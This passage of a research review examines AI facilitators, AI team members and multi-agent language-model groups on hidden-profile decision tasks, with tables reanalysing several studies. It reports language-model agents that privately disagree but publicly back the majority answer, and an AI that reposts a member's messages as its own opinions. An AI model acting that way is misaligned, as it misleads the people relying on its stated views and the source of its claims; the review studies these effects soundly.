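| Unshared facts mentioned about the best candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Messages agreeing on a candidate, compared with no AI | n/a | 57% more | 59% more |

The gain in correct decisions is unlikely to be due to chance, but for either kind of AI, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 44 points.

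Better sharing of unshared facts explains only part of the improvement. The rise from 1.7 to 2.3 facts with the group AI was statistically significant, on a test that looked only for an increase. The rise to 1.9 with the private AI was not significant, yet those groups improved just as much. Groups with a private AI repeated shared facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much they talked and how many different facts they mentioned. That may have left more room for useful discussion. In all three conditions, though, the average group did not mention most of the unshared facts about the best candidate.

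The results also exclude 48 of the 186 groups that started, 42 of them because at least one member never cast a final vote. Córdova and colleagues set these exclusion rules in advance, but the comparison could still be misleading if the AI's messages affected who stayed to the end.

### How much of the gain is agreement?

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. An AI facilitator could therefore raise the success rate by persuading the third member when the other two already favored that candidate.

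Groups with AI were unanimous far more often than groups without it. Córdova and colleagues report odds ratios of 4.11 for the private AI and 4.75 for the group AI. With 46 groups per condition, these ratios and their margins of error are consistent with 23 unanimous groups without AI, 37 with the private AI and 38 with the group AI. The rest of the table follows from the number of correct groups.

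| | No AI | Private AI | Group AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and correct | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Correct groups as a share of unanimous groups | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Groups that agreed were right about as often with AI as without it. If the private AI had raised the number of unanimous groups to 37 but left their accuracy at 65%, 24 groups would still have been correct. Greater agreement could therefore account for about nine of the private AI's 11 extra successes and about ten of the group AI's 11.

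The gain could still be real. The conditions with AI had 14 or 15 fewer split groups than the condition without it, but only three or four more groups that unanimously chose the wrong candidate. If the AI had merely pushed split groups to agree on a candidate at random, about ten more groups would have chosen the wrong one.

But split groups may not have been choosing at random, and many may already have had two votes for the best candidate. Córdova and colleagues do not report majority votes, and the effect of AI depends heavily on them. The table shows what the success rates would be under a majority rule if the same share of split groups had two votes for the best candidate in every condition.

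| Split groups with two votes for the best candidate | No AI | Private AI | Group AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| One third | 49% | 63% | 62% |
| Two thirds | 66% | 70% | 68% |
| All | 83% | 76% | 74% |

Under a majority rule, AI would have improved decisions by about 13 points if one third of the split groups had a correct majority, and by almost nothing if two thirds did. The published gain of 24 points matches this rule only if no split group had a correct majority, which seems unlikely because member 1 started with a sheet that favoured the right candidate.

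A supplementary table shows whether members had reason to vote as they did. Córdova and colleagues combined each member's sheet with every fact the group had mentioned, then checked whether those facts put the best candidate strictly ahead. Each cell below gives the number of correct groups out of all groups in that position.

| Members whose facts put the best candidate ahead | No AI | Private AI | Group AI |
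|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 | 15 of 33 | 10 of 23 |
| Two | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| All three | 9 of 15 | 10 of 12 | 13 of 19 |

With the private AI, nine of the 11 extra successes came from groups in which at most one member had the facts to justify the choice. There were fewer groups than without AI in which all three members had those facts. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private AI may have helped groups act on limited knowledge, for example by repeating facts that a member was inclined to discount. The other members may also have gone along with the one who knew most.

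Some of those votes may have been better informed than they look, because the table cannot reflect evidence that doesn't name an attribute. For example, a member who writes "A is exceptional in three areas" gives useful evidence under the counting rule.

The evidence that the group AI informed people is stronger. Seven of its 11 extra successes came from groups in which at least two members could see that the best candidate was ahead. All three members could see this in 19 groups with the group AI, compared with 15 without AI. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the larger rise in unshared facts.

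The choice of rule matters much less in the city experiment, where members reported what the group had decided instead of casting their own votes. The majority's report counted as the group's choice, and all the reports matched in 254 of the 281 groups.

### Why the results differ

AI groups did nine points worse than unassisted groups in one experiment and 24 points better in the other. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a gap that large would appear only about once in 100 times if AI had the same true effect in both. The different outcome rules may explain some of it, and the experiments differed in other ways that could have made an AI facilitator more or less useful.

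Starting preferences are one of the more convincing explanations. In the pilot experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups did far better when one member already preferred the best candidate, as in the professor task, than when everyone preferred the same wrong one, as in the city task. An AI facilitator only had to help the group take member 1's view seriously in the professor task, but had to help five people give up a shared preference in the city task. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that giving members the same wrong favourite would make their task harder.

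The professor task was probably easier than the other task, even though unassisted groups had similar success rates, 33% and 31% respectively. The 33% counts only unanimous groups, and under a majority rule it would be somewhere between 33% and 83%.

The **stated scoring rule** is another plausible reason. Groups choosing a city often heard enough to find the best one but weighed the facts differently from the researchers. Groups choosing a professor knew exactly how to weigh the facts, and the AI did the arithmetic. The groups that Lightle and colleagues studied also did well with notes, a checklist and an agreed formula. But a rule does not guarantee success. Among the groups without AI, there were 15 in which all three members could see that the best candidate was ahead, and six of those still did not vote for that candidate unanimously. Researchers could test how much the AI's arithmetic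 helps by having it list the ratings without adding them up.

Timing is a weaker explanation. The AI in the city experiment sent messages on a fixed schedule, and they averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators. Some participants said that it repeated itself or made them feel rushed. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that long messages may have left less time to think about the facts. However, the AI still drew out more facts despite its fixed schedule.

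In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model study conversations from an earlier set of groups and write its own rules for when to speak and what to say. They then used those rules to facilitate 462 conversations among 154 groups of three. The new facilitator spoke 24.7% less often than the earlier ones, which had followed instructions the researchers wrote for each task. Participants felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction, and their groups were about as productive. But the tasks had no right answer, every group had an AI facilitator, and the two sets of groups took part in separate studies. The results give some support for having a facilitator speak less to make discussion more pleasant, but they don't show that this leads to better decisions.

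Group size probably mattered less than it might seem. In the city task, the AI helped groups of five mainly by drawing out quiet members, though 39% of the groups with AI still had a member who added no new fact. In the professor task, members of the three-person groups took part fairly equally in every condition, so the AI had less opportunity to help in this way, yet these groups improved more. Size may still have affected the outcome because it is easier to get three votes to match than five.

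The experiments also used different models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5 is newer and may be better at judging when to speak, but neither team ran both models on the same task. A better model might not have helped groups choose a city, because GPT-4o had already brought out more facts and the groups failed to use them. Newer models now exist, so these results do not show the limit of what an AI facilitator can do.

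Participants received the cash bonus only if they voted unanimously for the best candidate, which gave them a reason to coordinate their votes. Groups with the group AI sent 54% more messages about how to reach a decision, and the bonus may have made people more willing to use the AI's summaries to settle on one answer. But the bonus cannot explain the result on its own, because groups without AI could earn it too, and money alone did not fix the problem in earlier experiments.

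The most likely explanation is that the professor task made it easier for the AI to help, because one member already leaned toward the right choice and a rule turned summaries into scores. The unanimity requirement probably also made the benefit look larger. Researchers could check this by running both facilitators on both tasks and reporting unanimous and majority decisions for each.

### What participants thought of the AI

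Participants in the city experiment rated the AI 0.41 points higher than the human facilitators on a five-point scale for encouraging people to share, and 0.59 points higher for summarising. They also rated it 0.38 points more distracting. Some appreciated the reminder to contribute, while one said it "singled me out". Groups in every condition thought they had done well and had a productive discussion, though about three quarters of them had chosen the wrong city.

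In the professor experiment, participants preferred the group AI to the private one on all eight questions, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in how much they felt they were collaborating with the AI. Some people with a private AI disliked that it gave each member different messages. Yet the same number of groups reached the correct decision with each kind of AI. Participants with and without AI gave similar ratings to the discussion and to how demanding the task was, even though the researchers measured a difference in their decisions.

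*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between ratings and results. In the larger of its two studies, 225 groups of three each held three five-minute discussions about how to divide a real donation among charities. One discussion had no AI, one had an AI that mainly summarised, and one had an AI that watched for problems such as early agreement. Participants clearly preferred having an AI facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. But they took turns no more equally with AI, and they wrote 14 messages per discussion instead of 15.

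Neither AI significantly increased agreement in that study, so not every AI facilitator produces the large rise in unanimity seen in the professor experiment. However, the charity groups had less room to improve, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion.

The AI facilitators did affect where the money went. One charity received 5.5 percentage points less with the AI that watched for problems and 3.8 points less with the AI that summarised. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the AI made unusual proposals seem more official by repeating them. This analysis was exploratory, and the task had no right answer, so we can't say whether the changes were for the better. On a hidden profile task, repeating what people have said could help either the best option or the decoy, depending on which facts came up first.

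### Testing questions and summaries separately

The professor experiment cannot show which of the AI's three kinds of message helped, because groups could receive all of them. In *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, Hsu (2026) separated two similar functions. Groups of three worked on a hidden profile task in a messaging app with an AI agent that asked for information, pulled together what people had said, did both, or stayed silent.

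Groups with the silent AI made the most correct decisions. The AI that only asked questions got people to reveal more unshared facts, but it made the task more mentally demanding and lowered the quality of decisions. The AI that only pulled information together gave people a better experience without improving what they shared or decided. The two functions worked better together than their separate effects would suggest, which gives some support to asking for missing facts first and then helping the group use them, but groups with the combined AI still did no better than those with the silent one. Hsu concludes that an AI agent can disrupt a group when its help does not match what the group needs at the time.

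An AI can help people before the discussion, so that it doesn't have to interrupt. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT ran an experiment with 391 small groups. In some groups, a chatbot first helped each person think through their own views without steering them towards any position. On a standard index of deliberation quality, these groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those of groups that had not reflected, and 0.27 higher than those of groups whose members had reflected without AI. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed.

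The index measures the quality of the discussion, not whether the group reaches the right answer, so we cannot infer from this result how the approach would work on a hidden profile task. Reflection could help members notice facts that count against their favourite, or it could commit them more firmly to the decoy before they have heard what the others know.

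## What changes when the AI holds or collects facts?

A facilitator that sees only the chat can't use a fact until somebody types it. Other AI systems don't have this limit. Some join the group as members with facts of their own, some question each member privately and report the answers to everyone, and some infer from people's behaviour what they probably know or prefer. In one experiment, an AI that held every fact more than doubled the rate of correct decisions. But such an AI can solve the task alone, so a correct decision no longer shows that the members pooled what they knew.

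### An AI team member

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, added a chatbot called Alex to the airline pilot task from the experiment on disagreement. Their 215 students had ten minutes to memorise facts about four candidates, then up to 30 minutes to talk face to face. They worked in 81 teams:

- 25 teams of three people had no AI.
- 28 teams of three people had an Alex that held all 40 facts.
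- 28 teams of two people had an Alex that held only the facts a third member would have received.

Alex ran on GPT-3.5 and answered questions that the team typed on a laptop. Its instructions were to treat all facts as equally important and compare each candidate's good and bad points. It recommended the best candidate when it had all the facts and a wrong one when it had only one member's facts. The teams knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

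| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with one member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct teams | 7 of 25 (28%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | n/a | 79% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI, out of five | n/a | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The fully informed AI raised the success rate by 40 points, though by a standard calculation the true gain could be anywhere from about 15 to 65 points. The 19 teams that chose correctly (79%, leaving out four of the 28 teams) were the same 19 that followed Alex's recommendation, so the result does not separate good judgement from obedience.

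There is some evidence that the facts mattered too. Of the 22 teams that got the fully informed Alex to list every fact it held, 18 chose correctly, compared with one of the other six. But the teams decided whether to ask, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to ask.

The rise in coverage is also hard to interpret. Teams had mentioned only about a fifth of the facts before they turned to Alex. The person at the laptop then read Alex's facts aloud, and each one counted as mentioned. Zercher and colleagues tested members' memory only before the discussion, so we can't tell how much members learned from hearing the facts read out.

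Alex may have helped mainly by serving as a set of notes. The students worked from memory, and before the discussion they could list only two or three of the six facts they had studied about each candidate. Groups in the experiment with plain ratings did far better when they could keep their sheets. A fair comparison would give some teams a printed list of all 40 facts and no AI.

A correct recommendation did not persuade every team. Nine teams with the fully informed chatbot, Alex, chose the wrong candidate, although Alex would have picked the right one by itself. In the original experiment with this task, every fully informed group chose correctly.

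### When the AI knows only part of the story

The partly informed Alex brought out more facts without improving decisions. If teams mentioned good and bad points at the same rate within the shared facts, and likewise within the unshared ones, the facts they mentioned would have put the best candidate ahead of each rival by about 1.2 points without AI, 1.8 with the partly informed AI and 4.5 with the fully informed one, compared with a true lead of six. The partly informed AI therefore strengthened the case for the best candidate only slightly, and teams did not act on the difference. Eight teams with the partly informed AI succeeded, and in each of them somebody had preferred the best candidate from the start.

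Zercher and colleagues describe three new imbalances between team and AI, in how teams used the AI, what they did with its facts and how far they trusted it. Teams with the partly informed Alex more often asked it for advice, questioned its answers and had it repeat its facts. They discussed its unshared facts at length, then mostly chose a candidate that a member had preferred beforehand.

The likely reason is that nobody could confirm what this Alex knew. Nobody could confirm a person's unshared facts either, but in the video recordings teams often seemed more surprised when an unshared fact came from the AI than when it came from a person. Members also rated Alex as much more of a tool (4.2 out of 5) than a teammate (2.4).

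Participants were right to doubt Alex's recommendation, which was wrong, but they should not have discounted its facts as well. An AI with partial knowledge might do better if it presented its facts as incomplete and made no recommendation, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also cannot fully separate the effect of Alex's partial knowledge from the effect of having only two people in the team.

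### Facts that nobody in the group had

An AI can also bring in information from outside the group. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) asked groups of four or five baseball fans to forecast 34 professional games. For each question, half the groups had an AI agent that followed the chat, looked for gaps in what the group knew and searched the web to fill them. Groups with the agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without it, a difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The agent made no reliable difference when groups predicted whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure.

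Schumann and colleagues suggest that the fans were too poor at predicting runs for extra information to help. Another possibility is that the agent found betting odds or forecasts based on them. Those would indicate the likelier winner but add little on runs, because that question already contained the bookmakers' estimate. Three of the four researchers work for the company behind the chat platform, and its software inferred each group's forecast from the messages instead of asking for a vote.

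An AI that collects outside facts could change the right answer on a hidden profile task, because those facts might favour a different option. Researchers would need to add whatever the AI found to the full set of facts before scoring the decision.

### A collector that hears each member privately

Suppose an AI asks X, Y and Z separately what they know about options A and B, then posts a combined list before they meet. When they answer, no one has heard the others' preferences, and no one can stay silent while the others talk. If people answer fully, the AI would soon hold almost every fact, unlike the private assistants that Córdova and colleagues tested.

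The list might still come too late, because people often stick with a choice they made on partial facts. An AI that collects facts would do best to ask people for them before they settle on a favourite, and to avoid asking which option they prefer.

Recent studies have tested parts of this role. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), an AI interviewed participants individually about their upbringing, important relationships and work, and asked follow-up questions within a time limit. An AI collecting facts could use the same format to ask what each person knows about every option and how they know it. People may answer such questions frankly. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) tested a virtual co-host that checks with people before it intervenes in a meeting, and one participant expected to be more honest with it than with a person "because it's an inanimate being".

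Passing on what people say is harder. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one condition, an AI posted its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinions. Because the AI also posted its own arguments, the seniors could not tell which messages came from the junior.

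Juniors participated more with the private channel but felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied. The counterarguments alone improved the atmosphere and raised satisfaction. Lee and colleagues studied how people experienced the discussion, so their results do not show how a private channel would affect the accuracy of decisions.

Disguising the source could be especially harmful in a hidden profile task. If the AI posts Z's fact a6 as its own, X and Y cannot ask Z where it came from, and they may take it for an argument the AI made up. The group could check the fact more easily if the AI named the source, or at least said that a member reported it, though some people will only speak in confidence.

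An AI that collects facts also has to put the answers together. In Hsu's experiment, groups whose AI agent only asked questions made worse decisions and felt less satisfied and less in control of the decision. Hsu attributes this to the agent bringing out facts without helping people combine them.

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) reverses the roles by having a human leader collect clues from AI team members, manage the time and combine what the team knows into a decision. Researchers could score an AI collector on the same three jobs, which would show whether it failed to obtain the facts or failed to use them.

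### Inferring what people know

Some systems do not ask people anything. In *A variational-autoencoder approach to solve the hidden profile task*, Pescetelli, Reichert and Rutherford (2022) built a bot that used only people's forecasts. Thirty teams of ten predicted whether it would rain. In each team, five people saw one weather indicator, three saw another and two saw a third. The indicators were equally important, so each should have counted for a third, but a simple average of the forecasts would weight them 50%, 30% and 20%.

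People who see the same indicator tend to make similar forecasts. Over 110 rounds, a variational autoencoder (a neural network trained to compress data into a few numbers and reconstruct the data from them) learned whose forecasts moved together. Pescetelli and colleagues used the result to sort each team into three clusters, without giving the program any record of who had seen which indicator.

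For the next 50 rounds, people could see each other's forecasts and revise their own. In 15 teams, the bot took one person's place at this stage and posted forecasts that favoured the smaller clusters. It weighted each cluster by one divided by the square of its size, so clusters of five, three and two got weights of about 10%, 28% and 62%. In the other 15 teams, a bot posted random forecasts.

Pescetelli and colleagues expected their bot to reduce polarisation, but it increased it, apparently because people in the minority yielded less to the majority. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team. One bot among ten team members could have little effect anyway. If its forecast were a plain weighted average and everybody adopted the team's average, the weights on the three indicators would move only from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 46%, 30% and 24%. People also had no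 way to tell each other what their indicator showed, so the bot could help a minority opinion survive but could not bring out the fact behind it.

Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, used people's messages instead. Their data came from 145 people in 29 teams of five, who had discussed an imaginary art heist by text chat for five minutes. Each person had two clues to help identify the culprit from five suspects, one that the whole team had and one that nobody else had. In most teams, some members could not message each other directly.

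Westby and Riedl then simulated an agent for each person. The agent began with that person's clues and used the messages they sent and received to estimate what they and each of their contacts believed. It combined these estimates as follows:

belief in a suspect ∝ (own person's belief) × (each contact's estimated belief)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α sets how much the contacts count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the agent's own person). Suppose there are two suspects, and the agent's person gives the second a 40% chance of guilt, while two contacts each seem to give 70%. With α = 0, the agent stays at 40%. With α = 1, it compares 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196 with 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054 and arrives at 78%.

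| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The people themselves | 66.2% |
| Agents that read the same messages | 77.2% |
| Agents after each also forwarded a random message to each contact | 79.0% |
| Agents after each also forwarded a chosen message to each contact | 82.1% |

Only the first row shows how people performed. The messages in the last two rows went from agent to agent in a simulation, so we don't know whether they would have helped people. Westby and Riedl also tuned the agents to perform as well as possible on the same data, which probably inflates their scores. Still, 11 of the 16 points between the first and last rows appear before any agent forwards a message. The chats already contained enough information for better answers, but people underused ambiguous clues and clues that ruled suspects out.

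Choosing which message to forward added about three points over forwarding one at random. That advantage might disappear in an ordinary meeting, where everyone has already heard every message. Each agent also chose the message that would bring a contact's belief closest to that of the person it was paired with, so if that person was mistaken, the agent could spread the mistake.

The heist was also easier than a standard hidden profile task. Agents that used only a person's two starting clues were right 48.8% of the time, far above the 20% expected from guessing, so most people did not start out favouring the same wrong suspect.

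### Could members defend the choice without the AI?

An AI that starts with every fact, or manages to collect them all, can find the best option and tell the group to choose it. An AI that infers members' beliefs may never learn the facts, but it can still change a decision by making one opinion look more popular. With all three kinds of AI, researchers need to test what members know after the AI is gone.

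Researchers could close the chat and privately ask each member to choose again, explain the choice and answer questions about facts that only other members had held at the start. Because people remember so little, asking about particular facts would be fairer than asking for a full list. Researchers could also ask what would change the member's mind. In the three-person example, A leads B by seven facts to four. Someone who understands the case should see that A would still win if a6 turned out to be false, but not if a4 to a7 all did. Someone who remembers only that the AI recommended A would have to guess.

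Comparing different versions of the AI would help show whether groups learn from the facts or rely on the AI's recommendation. Some groups could get only the recommendation, some only the AI's list of facts, and some both. If the recommendation alone works as well as both together, the list adds little to the decision. In another condition, the AI could give a complete and accurate list but recommend the decoy. Groups that use the facts should reject that advice, and members should be able to say which facts led them to reject it.

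## Can AI agents stand in for human group members?

Testing a facilitator on people is slow and expensive because detecting a realistic improvement can take more than a hundred groups, each with several people online at the same time. Groups made entirely of AI agents are cheap, and researchers can rerun a discussion with and without a facilitator as often as they like. Parisi and colleagues point out that much of what we know about AI facilitation comes from simulated or asynchronous discussions.

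AI agents fail hidden profile tasks mainly because the decisive facts never come up. People leave facts out too, but they also tend to keep their first choice after hearing the facts against it. Simulated groups can therefore give an early indication of whether a facilitator draws facts out, but they may overstate its effect on people's decisions.

### HiddenBench

Several studies of AI groups use HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks that Li and colleagues posted in 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They designed three of the tasks themselves, adapted five from experiments on people, and included the 57 computer-written tasks that passed their filter. Most tasks have four agents.

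Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, running each task ten times per model. After discussion, agents voted correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 67.1%, which was 31 points below its score with full information. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

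Part of this gap comes from the filter, which kept only the drafts that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only their own. Most of the tasks therefore suit a language model that has all the facts, but they may suit people less well. The table compares people and GPT-4.1 on the three tasks both attempted.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts, before discussion |
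|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people, but only 31% for the agents. Even a similar final score would not have made the agents good substitutes, because a facilitator has to address the cause of a failure.

### What happens when agents disclose everything

To find the cause, Li and colleagues changed one part of the discussion at a time, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks.

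| Change to the discussion | Correct votes afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds instead of 15 | 13.3% |
| Agents know that others may hold different facts | 36.7% |
| Agents have instructions to share everything | 46.7% |
| One agent has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
| Two agents have instructions to dissent | 34.2% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |
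| A "secretary" agent summarises the disclosed facts each round | 10.0% |

When every agent had to disclose its facts, 96.7% voted correctly. GPT-4.1 could evidently combine the facts, so the ordinary groups must have failed mainly because their agents did not share them. Agents that started with every fact but did not talk were correct 73.3% of the time, so discussing the complete set probably improved the agents' reasoning as well.

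Telling agents to share everything closed only part of the gap. Agents probably did not follow the instruction fully, since groups that did share everything almost always succeeded. The secretary's poor result suggests that forgetting was not the problem. A summary can only repeat facts that agents have already mentioned, and those mostly favoured the decoy.

The benefit of one dissenting agent is harder to interpret, because the instruction to dissent also changed how agents voted before discussion. The reported gains imply that 10% of votes in groups with one dissenter were correct before discussion, compared with 0.8% in ordinary groups. When all four agents were told to dissent, about 34% of votes were correct before discussion and 37.5% after. The dissenter may have helped partly by starting with the right answer, which also helps human groups a great deal.

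These tests cover only GPT-4.1 and three stories. Repeating a discussion shows how consistently the model behaves on that story, but little about how it would do on others. The jump to 96.7% is too large to be due to chance, but the drop after 20 rounds may not be. The prompt also told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged them from listing facts. *CollabSim* (2026), another method for testing groups of agents, includes a hidden profile task whose prompt tells agents that others may have information they lack. Judging by the table, telling agents this could change the results on its own.

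Adding agents seemed to make discussion less useful. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, each group size had its own tasks, and groups of six gained more than groups of five, so we can't attribute the whole decline to size.

### Newer models and better-run discussions

The original test used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still fail when agents simply take turns. Babu and colleagues tested 12 models with fixed turns and with Consilience, their program for steering discussions. The table gives the percentage of correct group decisions on HiddenBench for five of these models.

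| Model | Fixed turns | All the facts, no discussion | Consilience with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.5% | 35.9% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4% | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 82.6% | 93.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 46.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% | 100% |

The average across all 12 models rose from 26% with fixed turns to 83% with Consilience. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, rose from 43.1% to 100%.

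After each message, Consilience prompts every agent to rate how likely each option is to be correct. It uses the ratings and the transcript to estimate how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added evidence and whether the group is agreeing too early. If the group is confident but little new evidence has come up, Consilience prompts the agent whose view differs most from the group's to challenge the leading option. If the agents are repeating themselves, it prompts the one that has spoken least to add a new fact.

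The version in the table also tries each possible request, compares how the discussion would continue, and discards the unused branches. This is impossible in a human meeting, but the fixed rules did just as well without this step, averaging 84% across 15 models, compared with 28.5% for fixed turns. Asking people for their current views is a bigger obstacle, because stating a preference may commit them to it.

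Babu and colleagues also removed one kind of request at a time. Accuracy fell most when they removed the request for facts from agents that had said little. It also fell substantially without the request for new evidence, but only modestly without challenges. This supports having a facilitator ask quiet members for facts, at least when the members are AI agents.

Other researchers have changed the agents or the messages they receive. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trained agents over several generations on tasks like those in HiddenBench. From the first trained generation onwards, groups were right more often than equally expensive sets of agents working separately produced even one right answer, but these results come from tasks used in training. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested groups of up to 64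 agents with a program that passes each agent only the evidence it lacks.

These methods may improve teams of agents without making the agents better substitutes for people. If agents are already trained to pool facts, a facilitator has little to do. A facilitator also can't filter what people hear from each other when they meet in person.

### Why agents hold back

An agent may keep quiet because it disagrees with the majority. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in groups built from nine language models. In each round, every agent publicly recommended an answer and could share one private clue. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each agent for its answer and promised that nobody else would see it. They counted an agent as withholding if it privately disagreed with the majority but then publicly recommended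 the majority's answer. They do not assume that the private answer shows what the model believes.

Their mathematical model starts with a group in which nearly everyone is wrong. It has three quantities:

- c is the probability that an agent withholds its disagreement.
- a is the probability that an agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- γ (gamma) is the net rate at which open disagreement turns wrong answers into right ones.

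In each round, the few agents with the right answer lose a share c × a of their number to the majority. They gain a share (1 − c) × γ by speaking up. Their number grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when c is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical value is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. If agents more readily adopt the majority's answer, so that a = 0.9, the critical value falls to 40%. The group then needs more open disagreement to recover from its mistake.

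The gain from discussion shrank as withholding rose relative to this value, both on a hidden profile task that Mansuri and colleagues designed and on HiddenBench. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. In another test, making agents always side with the majority nearly removed the gain from discussion. Making them always state their own answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

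The model is incomplete because it tracks answers but not clues. It underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, which happens when members share private clues. Language models that reason at length before answering tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence for the correct one, much as people argue for a favourite. GPT-4o-mini got enough evidence into the discussion more often than these reasoning models did, but made less use of it.

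The choice of model could therefore determine how well a facilitator appears to work. A facilitator that asks for missing facts has more to contribute in a group of reasoning models, while one that helps members weigh the facts has more to contribute in a group of GPT-4o-mini agents. We couldn't tell from either result which of these groups people resemble.

### Do agents use the facts they hear?

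The forced disclosure test suggests that agents use facts far better than people do. In the earlier experiment with three lists, only 25% of people chose correctly when they received the remaining facts after making a first choice. We can't compare this directly with the 96.7% for GPT-4.1 because the tasks differ. A proper comparison would have people read out all their facts on the same three tasks as the agents.

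There are good reasons to expect AI agents to behave differently from people, though. GPT-4.1 received its facts and the earlier messages in writing, so it could hardly forget or misremember them as the students did in the experiment with plain ratings. The agents voted before the discussion, but the published prompts for later turns don't include that vote, so they may have had no earlier choice to defend. Unlike people, they also had no reputation in the group to protect.

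Later research shows that agents don't weigh facts neutrally either. For *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 decision tasks in which the complete set of facts always put one option two points ahead. They gave a model notes containing every fact, each tagged with the agents that had stated it. When the facts for the best option were unshared and those for a decoy option were shared, two small open models were right only about 55% of the time and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 73%. Removing the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 14 points for the small models and to 97% for DeepSeek.

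The models evidently gave a fact more weight because several agents had stated it, much as people give more weight to facts that others can confirm. But in these tasks, several agents knew a fact only because the researchers had given it to all of them, so the tags added no evidence.

Imel and colleagues also let agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds. The table shows how often each model was right.

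| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's majority vote after discussion | 24% | 32% | 25% |
| Separate reader with the transcript | 22% | 34% | 26% |
| Separate reader with no notes | 34% | 37% | 36% |
| Separate reader with all the facts | 70% | 62% | 90% |

A reader given the discussion transcript was less likely to choose the correct option than one given only the task and the options. The evidence in the discussions was mostly misleading, and agents in DeepSeek's groups stated only 1.7% of the unshared facts in full. Text matching produced this figure, so it probably missed some paraphrased facts. Asking agents to give their evidence before recommending an option raised the accuracy of Llama's reader by 31 points but made no detectable difference for Qwen. A facilitator that makes the same request could therefore look excellent or useless depending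 on which model simulates the group.

On tasks that require calculation, agents can also fail to combine the information they receive. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split data among 2 to 100 agents for 30 tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time. On the simplest tasks, it scored 88% for partly correct answers but only 62% for fully correct ones. The researchers take this as a sign that agents had most of the information but could not put it together. Sorting a list across many agents is very different from ruling out a flooded bridge, so this result doesn't contradict the forced disclosure test. But a high score on HiddenBench won't show that agents can combine every kind of information.

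Agents can also reach the right answer while the group's shared record is wrong. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on medical and disaster problems in which some of the facts were false. They answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time, and scored 43.1% for reconstructing the true facts. Often the question did not depend on the false facts. A simulated test that scores only the final choice would miss the errors in the shared record, and so would a facilitator that repeated the false facts in its summary.

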